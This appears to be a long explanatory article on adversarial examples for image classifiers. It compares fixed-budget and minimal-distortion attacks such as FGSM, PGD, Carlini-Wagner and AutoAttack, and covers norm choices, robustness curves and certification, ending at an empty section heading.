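# Adversarial examples with and without norm constraints, and what minimal-distortion attacks measure

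## Perturbations, norms and the ways of posing the attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, in most cases one that a person would still get right. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Photographs are the standard case. Mądry and Kolter's tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, show a picture that an image model labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a noise pattern chosen by an optimisation procedure and multiplied by 0.005, the model labels the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence.

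Researchers disagree about whether the change that produces an adversarial example has to be small, and about how to ensure that it is. Some fix a limit in advance and count only the errors caused by changes within it. Others search for the smallest change that causes an error and report its size. Still others would drop the requirement that an adversarial example be close to an original input. Mądry and Kolter ask on a slide, "Which δ are allowed?", where δ is the change to the input. They call the question important but set it aside. All these approaches use the same few definitions.

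### The model and its attacker

A classifier takes an input x and returns a score (also called a logit) for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. For an image, x is a list of d coordinates, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The attack in *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) works by reducing this margin.

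The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top answer changes from one class to another. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes that work on support vector machines, an older family of classifiers, uses "margin" to mean the smallest distance from any training point to that boundary. A distance between inputs is a separate quantity from a difference of scores, and much of what follows concerns how fast the score difference changes with distance.

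Training a model means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Training uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input. For each coordinate of the image, this gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease would raise the loss.

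A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides threat models in this way. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, while the most restricted black-box attacker sees only the class the model predicts for each query. Disputes about distance arise over what the attacker may change.

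Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs made to fool the model, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as one problem nested in another:

minimise over θ the average, over the data, of max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner search finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer search adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

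### Four measures of size

The perturbation, δ, is the difference between the altered input and the original, coordinate by coordinate. Its size under a stated measure is the distortion. Nearly all the work on images takes the measure from one family, the ℓp norms, written ‖δ‖p:

- ℓ0 counts the coordinates that change at all.
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
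- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ values are 2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. ℓ0 is usually called a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that perturbations become denser as attacks move from ℓ0 through ℓ1 and ℓ2 to ℓ∞. An ℓ0 attack makes a few large changes, while an ℓ∞ attack makes a faint change almost everywhere.

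Perturbation sizes measured in different norms are on very different scales, so intuitions about one norm will mislead when applied to another. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 coordinates. Image files usually store each coordinate as an integer from 0 to 255, so a change of 8/255, a common benchmark budget, is eight steps of brightness.

| Change to the image | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
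|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255 | 3,072 | about 96 | about 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One pixel from black to white | 3 | 3 | about 1.73 | 1 |
| Every coordinate by its full range | 3,072 | 3,072 | about 55.4 | 1 |

The first two rows have almost the same Euclidean length. The single white pixel is about 32 times as large as the faint change across the image under ℓ∞, but only 1/32 as large under ℓ1, and both orderings are valid. The gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 also widens with the size of the image, since a perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has ℓ2 length ε√d. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) bases one of its proofs on this relation.

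To judge whether an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 is large, we can compare it with the distances between images with different labels. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured these distances in several data sets, including CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. Among 10,000 of those photographs, the smallest distance between two images of different classes was 0.27 in ℓ∞, 3.61 in ℓ2 and 130.77 in ℓ1. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 therefore covers about 12% of the smallest distance in ℓ∞, 48% in ℓ2 and 74% in ℓ1.

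### Three ways of posing the search

An attacker has two conflicting objectives, to make the model err and to keep the perturbation small. Cinà and colleagues derive the main families of attack from them. The attacker can limit the size of the perturbation and search for an error, require an error and search for the smallest perturbation that causes it, or minimise a weighted sum of the two objectives.

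| Formulation | What the search optimises | What it must respect | Hard norm constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | maximise L(x + δ, y) | ‖δ‖p ≤ ε; valid pixel values | Yes |
| Minimal distortion | minimise ‖δ‖p | the top class at x + δ is not y; valid pixel values | No |
| Distance penalty | minimise distance + c · g(x + δ) | valid pixel values | No |

A hard norm constraint requires every candidate perturbation to stay within the budget ε, the largest distortion the attacker is allowed. Only the fixed-budget attack has this constraint. Staying below ε has no benefit in this attack, so it tends to use the whole budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change every coordinate by the full +ε or −ε, except where that would leave the valid pixel range.

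A minimal-distortion attack, also called a minimum-norm attack, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, with no fixed budget ε. Any misclassification satisfies the constraint, however small its margin, so the ideal solution lies at the decision boundary, with a margin of about zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, pose the targeted version, in which the model must output a chosen class t and the distance is ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

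The penalty form replaces the error condition with a term added to the distance. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives Carlini and Wagner's version, in which the distance is the squared ℓ2 length. The error term g is the amount by which the best other score exceeds the target class's score, or zero once the target class leads. An untargeted attack uses the margin, cut off at zero, in place of g. The weight c sets how much distance the search trades for progress towards an error.

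All three keep the altered image valid, with each coordinate between 0 and 1, so even an attack "without a norm constraint" can change the image only so much. For a 32-by-32 image, no valid perturbation exceeds 55.4 in ℓ2 or 1 in ℓ∞ (bottom row of the table of sizes). These limits are too large to keep the picture recognisable, since the ℓ2 limit is about 32 times the ℓ2 size of the faint change. If an unbounded search ends near the original, it must be for some other reason.

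As Dong and colleagues point out, the first two problems usually can't be solved exactly for a deep network. The penalty form is hard for the same reason, so every practical attack is an approximation. For one kind of model, though, the exact solution is a one-line formula.

### The distance to a straight boundary

Suppose a model separates two classes with a single score, s = w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. The model assigns the first class when s is positive and the second when s is negative. One can read s as the difference between two class scores, so |s| is the margin for a correctly classified input. The boundary is the flat surface where s = 0.

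To reach that surface the perturbation has to cancel the score, which requires w·δ = −s. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, limits how much a perturbation of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q · ‖δ‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. Putting |s| on the left and dividing gives ‖δ‖p ≥ |s| / ‖w‖q. Risse and colleagues give this proof together with a perturbation that attains the bound for each p, so the inequality is an equality at the best δ:

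distance to the boundary = |score| / (dual norm of the weights)

The result is older than the field. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits the general projection formula to Melachrinoudis (1997).

Take weights (3, 4) and a score of 5.

- In ℓ2 the dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 1. The best perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which points straight at the boundary.
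- In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, and the distance is 5/7, about 0.71. Both coordinates move by the same amount.
- In ℓ1 the dual norm is the larger weight, 4, and the distance is 5/4. The whole change goes into the second coordinate, where each unit buys most.

You can check any of them by multiplying out. For example, 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5, which cancels the score. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance geometrically, as the radius at which a ball growing around the input first touches the boundary. In two dimensions the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball a square and the ℓ1 ball a diamond, so they touch the line at different points and radii.

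The three formulations also give different results on this example. A fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5 in ℓ2 can lower the score by at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which leaves the answer correct. With ε = 2, it lowers the score by 10, to −5, and produces a confident error with twice the necessary distortion. The minimal-distortion attack stops at length 1, where the score is zero and any further step changes the answer. The penalty attack's result depends on c. For a move of length t towards the boundary, its objective is t² + c·(5 − 5t) as long as t is below 1, and the minimum is at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.2, the attack stops halfway to the boundary and finds no error. With c = 0.4 or more, it stops at the boundary, and raising c further has no effect because the error term is zero past the boundary and moving farther only increases the distance term.

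The formula ignores the valid range of the inputs. A move of 5/4 in one coordinate, for example, is impossible for a pixel that runs from 0 to 1. Enforcing the range can only increase the minimal distortion. The decision boundary of a deep network is also curved, so for such a network the formula is at best a local approximation, with the gradient of the margin replacing w.

Even so, it explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. Lecture notes from MIT show that, in the ℓ∞ case, moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε times ‖w‖1, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is usually large when there are many weights. If 3,072 weights each have size 0.01, moving one coordinate by 8/255 in this way shifts the score by about 0.0003, and moving all of them shifts it by about 0.96.

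### From distances to a curve

A single input has a minimal distortion, and a model needs a summary over many inputs. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at that budget. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal curve directly through distances:

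ρ(ε) = the share of test inputs whose minimal distortion exceeds ε

An input that the model already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so its minimal distortion is 0 and the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy. For example, if five images have minimal distortions of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, the curve is at 80% for ε = 0, 40% for ε = 0.5 and 20% for ε = 1, and it reaches zero at ε = 1.5.

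This definition connects the first two formulations, because a perfect fixed-budget attack succeeds on an input exactly when the budget is at least that input's minimal distortion. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) uses this connection by rewriting the minimal-distortion problem with an upper bound ε on the perturbation and adjusting the bound during the search.

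One run of a minimal-distortion attack yields a distance for every input, and counting the distances above each ε gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. A fixed-budget attack yields only one point per run. To get the rest, Dong and colleagues search for the smallest ε at which the attack works on each input. Cinà and colleagues do the same by doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until they have bracketed that smallest value, and then narrowing the bracket.

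Published curves follow more than one convention. Risse and colleagues plot robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, so their curves rise instead of falling. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, also define a variant that counts any change in the model's answer, whether or not the first answer was right, so it starts at zero for every model. Definitions of attack success rate also vary. Cinà and colleagues divide successes by the number of test inputs, so the success rate and robust accuracy add up to one, whereas Dong and colleagues, for untargeted attacks, divide by the number of inputs the model originally classified correctly. For the five images above at ε = 0.5, the first convention gives a success rate of 60% and the second gives 50%.

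The ideal curve requires knowing the true minimum distance to an error. For a deep network, an attack finds an error at some distance but may miss a closer one. Each measured distance is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum, as Scionis and colleagues stress. As a result, the measured curve lies on or above the ideal curve, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

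## The case for a fixed bound on the perturbation

Supporters of a fixed bound hold that a claim of robustness is meaningless unless it specifies which changes the model should withstand. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives an early argument for such a bound, based on the precision of sensors. An image file with 256 levels of brightness discards any finer detail. The paper argues that a classifier has no good reason to treat two inputs differently if every coordinate differs by less than the sensor can record. This leads to an ℓ∞ bound, which limits the largest change to any single coordinate.

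The same paper gives a quick way to search within that bound, the fast gradient sign method. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Close to x, the loss is roughly a straight-line function of the perturbation:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

As with the straight boundary in the previous section, the best perturbation moves every coordinate by the full ε, here in the direction of its gradient's sign:

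δ = ε · sign(g)

The attack needs only one gradient computation. For logistic regression, a linear model, it is exact.

On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used the method to make a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. When they included such examples in training, the deeper network's error rate under attack fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random noise mostly cancels out in a sum over hundreds of pixels, so a model can classify nearly all the points in the allowed region correctly and still fail at the few an attacker would choose.

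The sensor argument doesn't cover these MNIST tests. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the larger perturbations there by arguing that an MNIST pixel in effect records ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with a range of width 0.5 (0.25 in either direction), and that people read such images without difficulty. A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps of brightness. The benchmark budget of 8/255 is much smaller but still more than the sensor argument can support, so any defence of it has to rest on what people can still recognise.

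### Searching the whole allowed region

Mądry and colleagues make the bound part of the definition of robustness. They pose training as a nested problem, minimizing the model's loss at the worst perturbation in the allowed set S. If the loss there is low enough, no allowed attack can succeed, including ones nobody has invented yet. They trace this kind of formulation to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

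The guarantee depends on finding the worst point, and the fast gradient sign method often misses it because the loss is nonlinear within the region. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under this one-step attack but only 45.8% under a 20-step attack with the same perturbation bound. When they trained networks on one-step examples with a large ε, the networks learned to classify those examples correctly but showed no robustness to the stronger attack.

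The stronger attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name comes from minimising a function, and here the attacker applies it to the negative of the loss. In ℓ∞ it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Project back onto the ball. Any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value.
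4. Clip to the image range, so that no coordinate is below 0 or above 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any of the runs finds an error.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A coordinate that starts at 100 can therefore range from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the gradient is positive, the next step moves it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. A coordinate that starts at 250 could reach 258 under the ε bound alone, but clipping limits it to 255.

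In ℓ2, if δ is longer than ε, the attacker instead multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖2, which shortens it without changing its direction. Clipping the image to the valid range afterwards can't push it back out of the ball. The original image is already in that range, so moving an invalid coordinate to the edge of the range always brings it closer to its original value.

Random restarts matter because the loss has many local maxima, and a single run may end at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual images, and the runs ended at points far apart from one another but with very similar losses. They conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will find much better points, so a model that resists PGD should resist all such methods. They concede that isolated maxima with higher loss may exist. More steps and restarts still found some additional errors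 on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

Adversarial training then lowers the loss at the points that PGD finds. Danskin's theorem implies that this lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training. Small networks sometimes failed altogether, giving the same answer for every image.

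### What a stated budget makes possible

If a developer claims that a model classifies a given image correctly under every change of up to 8/255, a single perturbation within that limit that causes a misclassification refutes the claim. Nobody has to argue about whether the perturbation was small enough. Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited others to attack them within a fixed limit of this kind.

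A robustness claim that sets no limit on the perturbation would be false for every classifier. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell what the image showed. They therefore dismiss an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, because no classifier could achieve that against a competent attack.

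A common budget also lets outsiders run the same test on many models. The late-2020 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model at 44.04% accuracy under attack, close to their own figure of 45.8%. Four other published defences on the list score below 2%. Unlike several newer ideas, adversarial training against a strong attack held up under a later, stronger test.

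### AutoAttack and the standard budgets

The test behind those figures is AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe it as four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss;
- the same method with a loss based on differences between scores, which stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant;
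- a targeted form of FAB, an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation;
- Square Attack, which uses the model's scores but not its gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The test uses a second loss because a model with very large scores can have almost no gradient in the usual loss and still be easy to fool. FAB is a minimal-distortion attack, so even the standard fixed-budget test includes a search for the smallest perturbation.

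Croce and colleagues publish a demonstration with their software in which running several attacks finds more adversarial examples than running one. The model classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ordinary PGD left a robust accuracy of 58%. The first attack in AutoAttack fooled the model on 19 of the 46 images, and the second fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left a robust accuracy of 52%.

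RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. This means it can't rank every kind of defence, but Croce and colleagues argue that the excluded designs often make gradient attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples. They also flag AutoAttack results that look unreliable, invite attacks tailored to particular models, and show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model.

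The standard budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar data set with 100 classes), and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Croce and colleagues list these results for the best models in RobustBench's public collection:

| Data set and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
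| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinarily trained models in the collection score 0.00% at the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets. The best ℓ∞ figure for CIFAR-10 was 65.87% in late 2020 and rose by about eight points in the following years. The best model still fails on about a quarter of the test images under changes of eight brightness steps.

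The newest models in these tables date from 2024, which may reflect slower upkeep as much as slower progress. In August 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed RobustBench's code as last updated in March. Researchers still use the same test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 8/255 as its default budget and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable evaluation.

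Robust models also tend to do worse on unaltered images, which a ranking by robust accuracy alone doesn't show. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and still found a substantial loss of accuracy.

### Proofs within the budget

An attack can show that a model fails, but its failure to find an error doesn't prove that no error exists. A certificate provides that proof by establishing that, for a given input and budget, the model's answer is the same everywhere within the ball. The proof needs a stated budget to define which perturbations it covers.

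In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend this line of work against the charge that ℓp bounds are too weak, because real attackers needn't respect them, and too strong, because they assume an attacker who can set every pixel at will, when few have that much control over a model's input. Mangal and colleagues also concede that practitioners deploy vulnerable models anyway and that few have adopted certified defences.

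Defenders of a fixed bound reply that ℓp robustness is a minimum requirement. Whatever else an attacker might do, a model that changes its answer after a meaningless change of a few brightness steps is relying on something irrelevant to the picture. They add that the methods extend beyond ℓp balls. For example, a rotation moves an image far in ℓp distance, but the bound can be put on the angle instead.

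They also argue that nobody can formally define, in general, when two images mean the same thing. One could train a second model to judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once, which would make any proof that relied on the second model worthless. I see no easy way around this for anyone who wants a proof.

 The difficulty applies to certificates, though, and not to attacks, whose results people can inspect for themselves.

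Mangal and colleagues' claim that ℓp robustness brings wider benefits has mixed support. Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary model scored 74.4% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, while three ℓ∞-robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. But they report that adversarial training does help when all types of corruption are taken together. Robustness also does not ensure that a model sorts images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of robust ImageNet models.

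The formal case for certification is stronger. Mangal and colleagues define verified robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for. They prove that no attacker within the budget can push accuracy below this share, though estimating the share from a finite test set introduces sampling error. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is instead an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attack within the budget, and a better attack may lower it.

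The theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label stays the same throughout the ball around each input. The distances that Risse and colleagues measured are consistent with the first assumption for CIFAR-10. The closest pair of images from different classes was 0.27 apart in ℓ∞, while 2ε is about 0.06 when ε = 8/255. Distances between photographs can't show whether the second assumption holds, because it depends on what people see in the altered images.

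Certification also takes a lot of computation. For a general network, deciding exactly whether an adversarial example exists within the ball is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Mangal and colleagues cite leading methods that needed up to five minutes per image to settle 80% of cases on a small network. They therefore recommend training models to be easy to certify by limiting how fast the scores can change as the input changes. A deployed system could then check each input quickly and decline to answer when the check fails.

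### Where 0.3 and 8/255 came from

Critics object, with some justification, that the budget is arbitrary. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 steps of brightness for CIFAR-10 but gave no specific reason for either number, saying only that the allowed set should capture perceptual similarity. Croce and colleagues later took their thresholds from the existing literature, explaining that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary input within the budget.

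For MNIST, one can reconstruct a reason for the bound of 0.3 from the ink argument. If every pixel is either 0 or 1, a change of up to 0.3 leaves a 0 at no more than 0.3 and a 1 at no less than 0.7, so rounding to the nearer value restores the original. The same holds for any bound below 0.5, so the argument supports 0.3 but gives no reason to prefer it to other values in that range.

CIFAR-10 has a similar margin. Its closest images of different classes are 0.27 apart, so balls around them stay separate for any budget up to about 0.135, or 34/255. Separation doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same throughout each ball, but it shows that 8/255 is well below the budget at which the task would require two labels for the same image.

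Others think the bound is too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255, and concludes that this setting is unrealistically strong. The result matters for a system that has such a detector and faces an attacker who doesn't know about it, but a white-box attacker could treat the detector as part of the model and try to fool both. Detecting the images also doesn't correct the classifier's errors on them.

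Defenders of a fixed bound can accept that 8/255 has no special status. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and on that reading the bound only has to be small enough that a correct model would pass. For comparing models, using the same bound matters more than which bound is used.

Testing at a fixed bound works better for showing that a model fails than for ranking models that partly succeed, because rankings can reverse at another ε. Developers also train at the ε that the benchmark will use, and a single score at that ε doesn't show how accuracy changes beyond it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, was robust at every smaller ε, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond 0.3.

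## The case for minimising the distortion, and attacks that add a distance penalty

A test at ε = 0.3 would not have shown that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network failed just beyond that value. Researchers who minimise the distortion avoid this problem because they set no limit in advance.

Minimal-distortion attacks give a distance for each input, so a reader who thinks a threshold of 8/255 is too large can apply 4/255 to the same results. Anyone who wants to call a model robust must still say which distances matter.

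Minimising the distortion also gives a separate measurement for each input. A fixed-budget test at 8/255 gives the same result for an image that can be misclassified with a perturbation of 9/255 as for one that needs 40/255. One run also produces the whole robustness curve, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* gives this as the reason to prefer such attacks in evaluations. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) describes minimising the distance as equivalent to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε, and therefore as more general but harder.

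Minimising the distortion is harder than attacking within a fixed budget because the constraint is that the model must make an error. A fixed-budget attack can return to its norm ball by a simple projection, but no simple projection leads to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The first minimal-distortion attacks therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty added to the distance.

### The L-BFGS attack

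Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that makes a model assign a chosen wrong label l. They approximated it by solving

minimise c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, l), with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1

Here L is the training loss for the label l, so lowering it pushes the image towards that label. Their solver, box-constrained L-BFGS, is a general-purpose minimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the function curves. The box constraint keeps every pixel in the valid range.

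The weight c multiplies the distance. If c is large, the image hardly changes and keeps its label. If c is small, the image can change much more than necessary. A line search solves the problem with different values of c to find the one that gives the closest example with label l. The paper describes this as finding the minimum c, but with the formula as written, the closest example should come from the largest c that still produces label l.

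Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root mean square over the n pixels:

distortion = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n )

Distortion here is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by √n, where n is the number of coordinates, so it doesn't grow merely because an image has more pixels. Across six MNIST models, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so multiplying by 28 gives ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9. For AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 255 brightness steps per coordinate.

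Measuring minimal distortion revealed differences between models that a test at a single distortion budget might have missed. Among three linear classifiers, the one with the strongest penalty on large weights took the most distortion to fool, 0.14 against 0.062 for the one with the weakest penalty, but it also made more mistakes on unaltered digits (20% against 7.4%). The direction of the change mattered as well as its size. A small network that misclassified every adversarially altered image, at an average distortion of 0.058, made no errors under random noise of size 0.1.

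### Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty and changed nearly everything else. The condition that the model choose the target class t is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient, and they replace it with a function of the scores. If Zᵢ is the score for class i, then

g(x′) = max( (largest Zᵢ(x′) with i ≠ t) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Their standard attack sets the confidence parameter κ to zero, which gives the error term g from the first section. If the target's score is 4 and the best other score is 7, g is 3. With κ = 5, g keeps falling until the target leads by 5.

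Adding this term to the squared distance gives

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ)

Now c multiplies the error term, so a larger c pushes harder for a misclassification. The pixels must still stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensure this by writing each altered pixel as a function of a new variable wᵢ:

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so every wᵢ gives a valid pixel. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives about 0.98. Substituting this into the objective gives a problem with no constraints at all:

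minimise over w: ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · g(½(tanh(w) + 1))

They solve it with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts its step for each coordinate using past gradients. To avoid poor local minima, they start the search from several random points, none farther from the original than the closest adversarial example found so far.

The change of variables did not produce smaller distances than clipping the pixels after each step. On MNIST with random targets, the average distance was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with clipping. But the change of variables works with any optimiser, whereas clipping can disrupt one that carries information from step to step.

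The choice of g mattered far more. When Carlini and Wagner applied the same formula to the model's probabilities instead of its scores, the success rate in that comparison fell from 100% to 44%. A confident model's probabilities barely change near the original image. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight on the loss large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large near the boundary, so the distance penalty has almost no effect there and the search overshoots.

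The perturbations are so small that rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels can undo the misclassification. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel at a time, in whole levels, until the misclassification returned. They counted only attacks that still worked on the rounded image.

### Searching for the weight

Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that produces an error is usually a good choice. In 70% of cases, it gave a distance within 5% of the best that any c achieved, and in 98% of cases, within 30%. In their MNIST tests, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, and attacks with c above 1 always succeeded but found more distant examples.

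They find this weight, c, by a modified binary search. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the search multiplies c by ten after each failure until it first succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

| Step | c | Target class reached? | ℓ2 distance | Range still to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | No | – | above 0.01 |
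| 2 | 0.1 | No | – | above 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | 2.10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.55 | Yes | 1.82 | 0.1 to 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.325 | No | – | 0.325 to 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.438 | Yes | 1.74 | 0.325 to 0.438 |
| 7 | 0.381 | No | – | 0.381 to 0.438 |
| 8 | 0.409 | Yes | 1.76 | 0.381 to 0.409 |

Each row is a complete run of gradient descent, perhaps thousands of iterations long. The search returns the perturbation of length 1.74 from step 6. The smaller weight in step 8 did slightly worse, which can happen because each run can settle in a different local minimum.

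The search for c has to cover a wide range. *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021), which follows Carlini and Wagner's implementation, limits c to between 0.001 and one billion. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues found that the best c for individual MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and was often higher for adversarially trained models. With nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs took more than 35 hours.

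A less thorough search makes a model look more robust. When the same researchers ran the attack for 100 iterations with the weight c fixed, its average distance on ImageNet was 0.99, compared with 0.47 for the full search. DeepFool and several later attacks have no such weight.

Another option is to adjust the weight during a single run. The augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues (2020) raises the weight while the model still classifies the input correctly and lowers it after an error. Abrupt changes in the weight made the search unstable, so Rony and colleagues smoothed the changes. On one MNIST image, this reduced the norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses a similar scheme for inputs that must satisfy further constraints.

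Penalties are still used partly because they work with almost any measure of distance that has a gradient. Rony and colleagues applied their penalty method to CIEDE2000, a formula for how different two colours look, and to LPIPS, which compares two images by their features inside a neural network. The usual fixed-budget attack needs a simple projection onto a ball, which neither measure has.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

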